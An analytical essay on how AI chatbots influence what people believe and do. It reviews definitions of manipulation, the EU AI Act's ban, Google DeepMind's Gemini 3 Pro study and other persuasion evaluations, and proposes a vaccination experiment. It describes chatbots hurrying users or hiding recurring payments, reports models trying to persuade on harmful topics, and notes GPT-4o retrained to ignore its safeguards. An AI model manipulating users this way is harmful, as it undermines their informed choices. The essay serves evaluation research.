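In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues look at what happens to the user rather than at how the AI influenced her. They consider an interaction disempowering if it makes her beliefs less accurate or leads her to judgements or actions that don't reflect her values.

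In the example of the misstated public comment, the AI leaves the woman's beliefs and judgement about the forest intact. It would distort her beliefs if it told her that the land is only scrub, and her judgement if it pressured her into ranking economic growth above wildlife. The misstatement might be an accident, so most definitions of manipulation would not cover it, even though her action would still go against her values.

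Sharma and colleagues don't count every change in behaviour, or every decision to rely on an AI, as disempowering. If a chatbot writes the tenant's letter and it makes the case she wants to make, she has lost nothing by not writing it herself. This distinction is a useful addition when an AI influences people mainly through practical help, because help can lead to the wrong action without any argument. But it is hard to apply without knowing what the person values, and a transcript may not show that.

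### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, four conditions must hold for the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
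3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to the law firm Freshfields. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

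The ban differs from the philosophers' definitions in three ways. It covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, as well as hidden ones. It can also apply when no human intended the influence; the Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. But Article 5 does not prohibit manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm, however dishonest it is.

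Practical help often leads people to do things they would not otherwise have done. The vaccine chatbot in China, for example, led more parents to book appointments. But the third condition also requires that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and accurate answers about a vaccine and where to get it should improve that ability.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not extend the ban on manipulation. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the two prohibitions added from 2 December cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

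### Three ways to help someone give money

The definitions give different results when an AI makes it easier to act. Suppose a fundraiser's chatbot is talking with a woman who might support the Woodland Trust.

In one version, she has decided to give £10 a month and asks for help setting it up. The chatbot fills in the form, shows her that the payment is monthly and explains how to cancel, then waits for her to confirm.

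In another, she says she likes the idea but wants to talk to her husband first. The chatbot, which has already filled in the form, immediately shows her the confirm button and tells her, truthfully, that confirming will take ten seconds. Its designers chose that moment because they know that people who leave to think seldom come back.

In the last case, she agrees to give £10 once. The chatbot shows her a button labelled "Give £10", which sets up a monthly payment disclosed only in the small print.

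| Standard | Fills in the form she asked for | Hurries her before she can reconsider | Hides the monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if she can't easily see why the button appeared then | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Doubtful, as everything it says is true | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Only if it makes refusing harder | No |
| Mistake Account | No | Yes, if she acts against her better judgement | Yes |
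| Action that doesn't fit her values | No | Only if the gift doesn't fit them | Probably |
| Article 5 | No | Unlikely at £10 a month | Unlikely at £10 a month |

Hiding the payment is easy to condemn, but the harm would probably be too small for Article 5 to apply. The Commission gives misdirection, in which an AI draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another, as an example of a subliminal technique. The same design could well be illegal if the button committed her to a large loan.

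The definitions differ most on whether hurrying her is manipulation. All her options remain open, and she may be glad the next day that she gave. The Commission's examples also include altering people's sense of time to make them impatient, but showing a button at a convenient moment hardly does that. The best reason to object is that she had said she wasn't ready to decide.

A chatbot can save a user about as much effort by hurrying them as by giving them the help they asked for. Measuring how much easier an AI makes an action therefore can't show whether its help is manipulative. That also depends on whether the user has made up their mind and knows what they are agreeing to.

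### Does making action easier respect what people want?

There is a good argument that making it easier to act respects a person's choices. If someone wants to act and only a form is stopping her, completing it for her lets her do what she already wanted. She acts for her own reasons and can still refuse. People more often complain about the opposite practice, which Cass Sunstein and others call "sludge", where something is deliberately made harder than it needs to be so that fewer people do it. Hiding the button for cancelling a subscription is an example, and if that is wrong, a company can hardly be blamed for making the button easy to find.

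The French canvassing trial gives this argument some support. Nearly everyone who registered because of a canvasser's visit went on to vote that year, so most of them had evidently been unregistered for some reason other than not wanting to vote.

Practical help can also make manipulation unnecessary. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend might manipulate her into keeping to her decision, and this might support her autonomy overall, but Noggle finds it plausible that helping her some other way would be better. For example, a friend or a chatbot could find her somewhere to stay and book a taxi.

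But the argument assumes that people know what they want before they get help. Some people who haven't acted are still deciding, and others have changed their minds. Effort and delay give them time to think. Noggle cites Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance to temptation until she forms an intention that doesn't reflect her considered values. A chatbot may be able to produce the same kind of intention without wearing her down, by offering the button at the right moment.

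Consumer law protects people from some hasty decisions by giving them a cooling-off period. In the EU, people have 14 days to withdraw from most online contracts. Discomfort can also protect people's values. In the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, most people cheated only when they could use a machine to avoid stating the lie themselves.

These examples don't show that forms should be difficult. A cooling-off period lets people change their minds after buying something without making it harder to buy. A long form is a poor substitute, because it discourages busy or less educated people whether or not they have doubts.

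Some actions can't be undone, though, so any delay has to come before them. For example, a person can't take back a break-up message that a chatbot wrote and she sent word for word. An AI that respects what people want would sometimes have to slow them down slightly before they take such actions. It also has to judge whether someone who says "I'll do it later" is putting off something she wants to do or politely refusing.

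### Google DeepMind's test of beliefs and actions

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They treat manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and consider it harmful in itself, even if it fails. They therefore measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics (its "propensity") and how much people's beliefs and actions changed (its "efficacy").

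Participants rated their view of something on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then discussed it with an AI for at least five exchanges, and the rest read information cards. Everyone then rated their view again and had two chances to act. The AI always had a hidden goal of winning people over to one side. In half of the conversations, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or make things up.

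The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows how much more a conversation affects people than one-sided reading does. The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues instead compared persuasion with a chat about a neutral topic.

There were three subjects:

- **Public policy:** Participants considered a national issue, such as police use of facial recognition. They could then say that they would sign a petition, and give part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group.
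- **Finance:** They divided an imaginary £1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen.
- **Health:** They compared two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then ask to speak to a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred.

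The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if someone who initially disagreed with the AI's position crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if someone who started neutral or in agreement moved at least half the remaining distance to the AI's end of the scale. The percentages below come from their published counts.

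| Outcome | AI told to use tactics | AI given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Would sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
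| Staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, the AI changed beliefs more than the cards did. It also led more people to say they would sign the petition, and more to stake their bonus. Its effects on donations and on requests for a financial adviser could be due to chance.

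In health, the AI flipped more beliefs than the cards only when the researchers had told it to use tactics. When they gave it only the goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Neither version detectably changed what people did.

### Why beliefs and actions came apart

The health study can't show that beliefs mattered less for action in health than in policy, because the AI's effect on health beliefs was small. In policy, the AI that used tactics raised the log-odds of a flipped belief by 0.74 and of signing a petition by 0.29, about 40 per cent as much. If actions followed beliefs at the same rate in health, the odds of acting would rise by a factor of only about 1.15. The measured factor for asking for a health adviser was 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.87 to 1.32, which includes 1.15.

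Another problem is that participants could take the measured actions without favoring the option the AI argued for. The AI recommended one supplement over the other, but participants could buy a trial of whichever they preferred at the end. Someone who switched from the gentle sleeping tablet to the strong one might be no more willing to pay for either. Similarly, participants could stake a bonus on any mix of funds they had settled on, and more people may have done so because the discussion had made them more confident in their choice.

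The petitions are harder still to interpret because each person saw one that matched her final view. Akbulut and colleagues describe the outcome as signing a petition aligned with the AI's goal. If they counted only those signatures, changing people's minds would raise the count even if nobody became more willing to act. Assuming everyone who began on the side the AI favoured stayed there, about 77 per cent of people finished on that side after talking with the AI that used tactics, compared with 69 per cent after reading the cards. If people on that side were equally likely to sign in both groups, this difference alone would raise signing from 33.6 to about 37.7 per cent, which is about three-fifths of the rise to 40.3 per cent.

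This would support the belief explanation, at least for people who changed sides. But if signatures for either side counted, changing sides would not by itself raise the total. The increase would then mean that the conversations had made people more ready to act on whatever view they ended up with.

Differences between the subjects also reflect how well the cards worked. The health cards, which looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, changed beliefs more often than the cards on other subjects. Participants also thought less of the health conversations, rating the AI's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 when it had only the goal, compared with 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safeguards on health topics made the model stick closely to its instructions.

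Beliefs and actions also followed different patterns across countries. Indian participants were more likely than the others to agree to act in policy and health, though their beliefs strengthened less often. These figures combine the AI groups with the people who read cards, so they don't show that AI affected Indian participants differently. Indian participants may just have been more willing to say yes.

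### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics, chosen with the help of outside experts:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or belittling an outside group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers measured the tactics only in the policy conversations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when they had told it to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when they had given it only the goal.

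The more manipulative version used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other, but the two did not detectably differ in any of the four policy outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with action.

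These associations don't show which tactics work. The model may have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look counterproductive. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random. It suggests telling the model to manipulate people added little to what it could already do by arguing for one side.

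The counts are uncertain. Another AI model identified the tactics, and its judgements were 94.8 per cent accurate on clear examples. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, they were 57.3 per cent accurate, measured against ordinary people's judgements. Experts agreed slightly more with the model than with those people. Their agreement with the model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

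None of the eight tactics involves planning or practical help. A model could get someone to choose a time, write her message for her and put the button in front of her, and still score zero. This is reasonable when the help is honest. But the model could also score zero for hurrying the woman who wanted to talk to her husband. False urgency means pressuring someone by citing limited time or supply, and the chatbot told her only that giving would take ten seconds. Hiding a monthly payment doesn't clearly match any of the eight tactics either.

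Everyone in the study also had the same simple choices after the conversation. This held practical help almost constant, so the study tested how the AI could influence people with words.

### What other tests record

Some tests record only whether a model tries to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), from the research organisation FAR.AI. One model is told to persuade a simulated user, played by a second model, and a third judges whether the first model's messages attempt to persuade. The 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct people for ransom.

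Many of the models tested in 2025 tried to persuade on harmful topics. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in about 30 per cent of the most ethically fraught cases. GPT-4o refused to persuade on 10 to 40 per cent of the plainly harmful topics, but almost never refused after researchers retrained it to ignore its safeguards.

Kowal and colleagues have good reasons to count attempts. Researchers can't ethically test whether a model can talk real people into terrorism, and even a very low success rate would be serious. But Google DeepMind's results suggest that counting attempts is a poor way to predict how many people an AI will influence. Simulated users can also change how a model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when the model was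 told to use them.

APE includes requests for action, such as asking the user to grant the model full access to a computer system. But it records whether the model argued for access, so it wouldn't show how successful a model could be at getting access by making it easy to grant.

Other tests record changes in opinion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether AI changes people's views in the way that good public discussion does. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions about an issue, receives balanced information, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again.

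In one study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six AI models, none of which had instructions to persuade. Most people discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same directions as they had in the polls. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern.

This is encouraging, but Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that different processes can produce similar results. The polls also brought people's views closer together, which the AI conversations did not. DeliberationBench didn't record whether anyone acted on a changed opinion. Its standard would also be hard to apply to practical help, because a deliberative poll ends when people have given their views.

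A few tests do record behaviour. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test (2024), one model played a con artist and tried to get another to hand over money. This provides little evidence about people, since a model loses nothing when it gives away imaginary money. Google DeepMind's early tests used human participants and recorded whether a chatbot could get them to follow a link or give to charity. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) measured trust, compliance and decisions in a controlled study with 120 people. Appeals to authority had the strongest effect and took the longest to wear off, though the sample is small for ranking tactics.

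### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for manipulation to its framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro using the methods of Akbulut and colleagues.

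In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it mainly to its rules for models and users.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, as Article 5 does. They argue that testing before release should also look at how a model tries to influence people, because its behaviour is easier to observe at that stage than the harm it might later cause. They add that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they have to use small donations and bonuses as substitutes.

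Both approaches could miss harmful practical help. Experts who think only of what a model might say will leave it off their list of manipulative tactics. A test of outcomes will detect it only if the model can provide it, and in Google DeepMind's studies the AI could only talk. King says the company plans to study how agentic capabilities affect manipulation, which would include systems that can complete the form themselves.

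## How to design an evaluation that separates the explanations

Researchers could measure how much practical help matters by giving it to a random subset of people. If they also randomly assigned arguments and if-then plans, one experiment could test all three explanations. The design below is a proposal for such an experiment.

Suppose a health service offers free flu vaccinations at walk-in clinics throughout October. The vaccine is safe for nearly everyone who has no medical reason to avoid it. But getting it takes a trip, a medical form and a wait, so people can easily put it off. Clinic staff record who comes, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. People disagree about flu vaccination, which leaves room for attitudes to change.

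Leventhal and colleagues used vaccination in a similar way in their tetanus trial, but such experiments are still rare. *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* tested flu vaccination messages on college students. It reports that, in nearly 70 years of research on frightening messages, as few as six studies had randomly varied both the threat and people's sense that they could do something about it, and then measured behaviour.

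### Eight combinations and a control chat

Each participant would chat with an AI for about ten minutes. In eight of the nine groups, the chatbot would ask the person to get a flu vaccination that month. It could also provide any of three ingredients:

- arguments, meaning accurate facts about what winter vaccines prevent and answers to the person's doubts
- an if-then plan, in which the person picks a day and time and links the visit to something they will already be doing
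- practical help, in which the chatbot fills in the medical form from the person's answers, leaving them to check it and show it at the clinic

Each ingredient would be present for half of these people, independently of the others, which gives eight groups. One group would get all three ingredients, and another would get only the request. A ninth group would be the control, and its chatbot would discuss recycling and never mention vaccination.

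Everyone, including the control group, would already have the health service's usual letter with the clinics' addresses and opening hours. Any effect of the form would then come from the work it saves, not from telling people where to go.

A booked appointment might help people more than a completed form, but it also sets a day and time, which is most of what a plan does. Using a form and a walk-in clinic keeps practical help separate from planning.

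Arguing takes longer than asking, so the groups could also differ in how much attention people receive. To prevent this, the chatbot could add neutral conversation to the shorter sessions. Researchers can control the length of an AI's messages quite closely. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues kept their AI's messages to about 51 words to match human debaters.

### What to measure and when

Before the conversation, participants would rate flu vaccination from 0 to 100 and say how likely they were to get vaccinated that month. Researchers would use the ratings to sort participants into supporters, undecided people and opponents, then randomly assign the people in each category to the nine groups.

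Participants would answer the same questions after the conversation but before the chatbot started on anyone's form, since a finished form could itself affect the answers. Supporters would also be asked a question that few people will answer at the maximum, such as how long they would be willing to queue. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report a check suggesting that the difference they found between supporters and other people did not arise because supporters had reached the top of the rating scale. The added question would test this directly.

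Asking people about their intentions can prompt them to act, so only a random half of each group would get these questions. Comparing the two halves would show whether the questions changed behaviour.

The main outcome would come from the clinics' records at the end of October. Measuring action within minutes would underestimate the effect of plans, which seem to work mostly as reminders.

In November, the health service would offer Covid-19 vaccinations at similar clinics with a similar form. The chatbot would not have asked people to get this vaccine or helped them do so. If its arguments had made people more favourable to winter vaccines, more of them should get the Covid-19 vaccine too. Some people accept one vaccine and distrust the other, so a pilot study should first check that the arguments are relevant to both.

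Participants' ratings of the chatbot would be little use. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that participants in experiments on personalised AI advice moved their rankings closer to the AI's, with no detectable change in their opinion of the AI.

### What the results would mean

| Comparison | Belief explanation | Cost explanation | Request explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request and control chat | Small difference | Small difference | Large difference |
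| With and without arguments | Large difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| With and without the completed form | Little difference | Large difference | Little difference |
| Attitudes after the conversation | Higher with arguments | No change | No change |
| Covid-19 vaccinations in November | More common with arguments | No change | No change |

AI may well work in more than one of these ways, in which case the experiment would show how many percentage points each ingredient adds.

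A gain from planning would be harder to interpret, because a plan both saves effort and works as a reminder. Researchers could text a reminder to a random half of every group. If plans work mainly as reminders, they should help people less when those people also get the text.

Practical help could also affect the November results. A person who goes to one clinic may find it quick and painless, and be more willing to go to another. If Covid-19 vaccinations rose as much among people given only the form as among those given only the arguments, the rise would no longer be good evidence that the arguments had changed beliefs.

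Researchers should compare the effects on supporters, undecided people and opponents in log-odds as well as percentage points, because the same change in log-odds can produce different percentage-point gains in each group.

### How many people the experiment needs

The date-and-time prompt in the workplace trial raised flu vaccinations by 4.2 percentage points, so a new experiment should be able to detect an effect of about 5 points, such as a rise from 40 to 45 per cent.

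By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. Estimates vary around the true effect, and 80 per cent of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors from zero. For two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is:

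*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For rates of 40 and 45 per cent, each group needs 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people. Nine groups of this size would need 13,770 people, slightly fewer than took part in the petition experiments.

Estimating the average effect of an ingredient requires far fewer people, because all eight groups contribute to the estimate. Four groups get the completed form and four don't, so 1,530 people with the form and 1,530 without it are enough.

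| What researchers want to detect | People needed across the eight groups |
|---|---|
| The form adds 5 points, averaged over all combinations | 3,060 |
| The form adds 5 points to a bare request | 12,240 |
| The form adds 5 points more with arguments than without | 12,240 |
| The form adds 2.5 points more with arguments than without | 48,960 |

The last two rows concern an interaction, the extent to which one ingredient changes the effect of another. If the form adds 2.5 points without arguments and 7.5 with them, its average effect is 5 points and the interaction is also 5 points (7.5 minus 2.5).

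Interactions are hard to measure because each one is the difference between two effects, each estimated from only half of the people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, shows that the standard error is twice as large as for an average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment needs 4², or 16, times as many people.

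According to the post, an experiment with 80 per cent power to detect an average effect has only 10 per cent power to detect an interaction half as large. When an interaction in such an experiment is statistically significant, its estimated size is on average more than three times too large.

*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives an example in which halving the size of an interaction quadruples the sample needed to detect it. An interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 people, one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

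Some interactions are larger and therefore easier to detect. In the tetanus trial, for example, help with planning worked only for students who had also read about the danger. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the expected size depends on the interaction's shape, such as whether one ingredient weakens, removes or reverses the other's effect.

Testing whether the form helps supporters more than opponents has the same difficulty, because it also requires estimating a difference between two effects. An experiment with 12,240 people, half of them supporters, could detect a gap of about 5 points but would probably miss a gap of 2 or 3.

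The choice of scale can also create an interaction. Suppose that 10 per cent of people act after a bare request, and that arguments and a form each add one unit of log-odds. Either one alone raises the figure to 23 per cent. Adding the two gains in percentage points would give 36 per cent, but adding them in log-odds gives 45 per cent. The arguments and the form therefore seem to reinforce each other in percentage points, even though neither changes the other's effect in log-odds. Researchers should decide which scale to use before they see the results.

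Detecting effects on rare actions takes larger samples. Raising the share of people who act from 40 to 45 per cent multiplies the odds of acting by 1.23. The same proportional increase in odds would raise a 10 per cent rate to only 12 per cent, and detecting that would take about 3,830 people per group.

Some people will also turn down the chatbot's offer to complete the form. If half do, the average effect will be about half as large, and detecting it will take about four times as many people. Leaving these people out of the analysis would not solve the problem, because they are probably less keen on vaccination and researchers can't tell who in the other groups would have refused.

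### Why asking about attitudes afterwards is not enough

A cheaper experiment would give everyone in the treated group the same persuasive conversation, measure their attitudes afterwards and test whether attitudes account for the effect on action. In this method, called mediation analysis, researchers multiply how much the conversation raised attitudes by how strongly attitudes predict action among people who had the same kind of conversation. They treat the product as the part of the effect on action that came from changed attitudes.

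Random assignment determines who has the conversation, but not whose attitude improves. A person who takes care of her health may both like vaccines more and be more likely to go to a clinic. Attitudes will then predict action even if changing someone's attitude would have very little effect on what they do.

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, a guide for social scientists, shows how large this error can be with a simulation. Its numbers could describe a persuasive chat, with *chat* equal to 1 for people who had it and 0 for the rest, and *health* standing for how much a person cares about health:

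attitude = 0.2 × *chat* + *health*

action = 0.1 × attitude + 0.5 × *chat* + *health*

The chat raises attitudes by 0.2, and each unit of attitude raises action by 0.1, so only 0.02 of the chat's effect on action comes from attitudes. The other 0.5 comes from something else, such as the request.

But researchers can't see how much each person cares about health. According to the first equation, *health* equals attitude − 0.2 × *chat*. Substituting this into the second gives what they would find in the data:

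action = 1.1 × attitude + 0.3 × *chat*

They would therefore estimate the effect of attitudes as 0.2 × 1.1, or 0.22, which is eleven times too large. They would conclude that changed attitudes explained 42 per cent of the chat's effect, when the true figure was 4 per cent.

Measuring how much people care about health would help, but another, unmeasured trait could still matter. Even with no unmeasured traits, the method can fail if the chat changes some people's attitudes but a change in attitude would lead different people to act. Suppose the chat raises opponents' attitudes by one unit, but they are still too hostile to act. Supporters would act if their attitudes rose by one unit, but the chat doesn't change their attitudes. If half of the participants are opponents and half are supporters, the chat raises attitudes by 0.5 on average, and a one-unit rise in attitude would raise action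 by 0.5 on average. Multiplying the averages gives an effect of 0.25, even though nobody acted because of a changed attitude. Something like this may have happened in the petition experiments, where ratings and signatures rose mostly among different people.

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that mediation analysis without an experiment is likely to be biased, and that even experiments cannot remove every threat to its conclusions.

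### What randomising the ingredients can show

Randomly varying arguments, plans and help avoids the hidden-trait problem, because people who care about their health are equally common in every group. EGAP describes an example from Malawi in which some families received cash on condition that their daughters went to school, and others received it unconditionally. Girls in the unconditional group were less likely to become pregnant or marry, so compulsory school attendance probably does not explain these effects of the cash.

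The experiment would still measure only the effect of each ingredient, not the psychological process behind it. Asking someone to choose a day and time also gives the impression that the vaccination matters, and completing the form may suggest that most people get vaccinated. Either could change a belief without an argument. A participant might also feel she owes the chatbot something for its help.

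Researchers can partly check for this by asking people how important they think vaccination is and how many others they expect to get it. They can safely compare the answers of people with and without a plan because the plans were assigned at random. If planning doesn't change the answers, it probably didn't work by sending a signal. Otherwise, the signal may have contributed, but researchers couldn't estimate how much without facing the problems of mediation analysis.

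Arguments can also affect more than attitudes. After a chatbot has explained the vaccine for several minutes, people may find it awkward to refuse its request. To control for this, an extra group could hear equally long arguments about something irrelevant, such as recycling, followed by the same request.

### Telling welcome help from manipulation

Practical help could have a large effect without people being glad of it, so researchers could ask participants about a month after the conversation whether they would make the same choice again. Researchers should first explain what the chatbot was trying to do and how, because people can't say whether they accept something they don't know about.

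The analysis should include everyone in each group, not only people who got vaccinated, because the form may lead different kinds of people to get vaccinated. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people get vaccinated after a bare request, and 2 of them regret it. With the form, 45 of every 100 get vaccinated. If 2 people still regret it, the extra vaccinations were probably welcome. If 5 regret it, the form led to 3 more regrets along with the 5 extra vaccinations.

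Researchers should also ask the question of people who did not go. Some will wish they had gone. If fewer people say this in the groups that got the form, the chatbot helped people do what they wanted.

Later approval doesn't prove that the influence was fair, because people tend to justify what they have already done and can be glad of the result of a trick. Researchers should also test whether participants knew what they were agreeing to. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance study, participants took a multiple-choice quiz on how the investment worked before deciding whether to stake their bonus. A vaccination quiz could ask about common side effects, whether the person is free to refuse and how to withdraw the form. If the chatbot's help raised vaccinations but lowered quiz scores, it may have hurried people.

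The day after the conversation, researchers could text participants to ask whether they want to keep or delete their completed form, with one tap for either answer. If deleting it took several steps and keeping it took none, many people who no longer wanted the form would keep it anyway. Only some participants should get this text, because it would also remind them to go.

A vaccination can't be undone, so any chance to withdraw has to come before the injection. For a donation or a subscription, researchers could offer a refund a week later. If the people who received practical help asked for their money back much more often than the other participants, the chatbot probably got them to act before they were ready.

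### What a harmless experiment can't test

Ethical experiments can involve only small stakes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that they are still informative, because minor harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. But an AI might need to overcome different obstacles to get people to do something harmful. People put off vaccinations because they are busy or forget, whereas suspicion or conscience might stop them from handing over a password. Filling in a form for them would do little to overcome suspicion or conscience, so a harmless substitute should involve the same kind of obstacle as the harmful act. The die-rolling experiments on dishonesty did this with very small payments.

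Results for easy actions may not apply to hard ones. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a petition, a vaccination and a weekly commitment such as volunteering, and compare the effects in log-odds. If arguments had similar effects on all three but help had larger effects on harder actions, tests using petitions would underestimate what an AI agent could do.

The proposed experiment would also recruit people who had agreed to talk. Velez and colleagues argue that studies of this kind probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Researchers could instead invite randomly chosen members of the public to chat and compare them with people who weren't invited. But if only 2 per cent accepted and the conversation raised their vaccination rate by 5 percentage points, the average effect across everyone invited would be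 0.1 points. Detecting that at a base rate of 40 per cent would take about 3.8 million people per group. It is more practical to measure separately how many people accept and how the conversation affects those who do.

### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

The experiment needs human participants because it has to vary the time, effort and discomfort that acting involves. A language model playing a participant can say it would go to the clinic, but it doesn't have to leave work early, fill in a form or feel the needle. Simulated participants would be much cheaper, though, and could be asked to do harmful things without anyone getting hurt.

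*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, who were parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. The parents had 2,790 conversations with an AI sales agent, and 793 of these ended in a payment. Chen took a sample of the conversations, cut each off at several points and had a language model write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

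The simulation was fairly accurate for parents who eventually paid. Among parents who did not pay, 25.1 per cent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much the service cost.

Simulated customers also made pressure look more effective than it was. After a sales pitch, they seemed to be considering a purchase 75 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for real customers. When the model was told it could be uninterested or impatient, the simulated customers became more resistant in general, but they then showed less interest than the real parents who went on to pay. Chen studied only one service, in one language, but a developer who tested an AI persuader on simulated customers could easily conclude that pressure works.

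Simulated people may also act on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. Real participants' belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with their environmental action. In answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt.

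The model behaved as though the belief explanation were largely true, so an evaluation that relied on the model would tend to find that changing minds changes behaviour, whatever real people do. Li and Ji also tried telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes. This improved its estimate of the effect on action for one message, made almost no difference for another and made the estimate much worse for a third. The models they used were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better, but developers would have to check this against experiments with real people.

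Checking that simulated answers look realistic is also not enough. Giving the models examples from similar respondents made their individual answers more accurate but worsened their estimates of the messages' effects in eight of nine comparisons.

### What transcripts can add before release

Simulated users are more useful for finding out what a model tries to do. Before release, developers can run thousands of conversations and have people or another AI code the transcripts. The coding should cover practical help as well as manipulative tactics. For example, coders could record whether the model fills in a form nobody asked for, returns to a request after the user has refused, or asks for confirmation before explaining what the user is agreeing to.

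Coders need clear examples and a check on their accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, tested their AI judge on 499 model replies, using 5,401 human annotations. Some kinds of practical help should be easier to identify than guilt or fear because the help, such as a completed form, is visible in the conversation, though coders still have to judge whether the user wanted it.

In the vaccination experiment, transcripts would also show whether each group had the kind of conversation it was meant to have. A chatbot that wasn't told to help people plan might still ask, "Could you go on Saturday?" If that happened often, the experiment would underestimate the effect of planning.

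Transcripts can't show which of the model's moves caused people to act. For example, the model may offer a form mostly to people who already sound willing, which would make forms look more effective than they are. But if the experiment showed that offering people forms they hadn't asked for led them to take actions they later regretted, developers would have good reason to count these offers in the transcripts of every new model.
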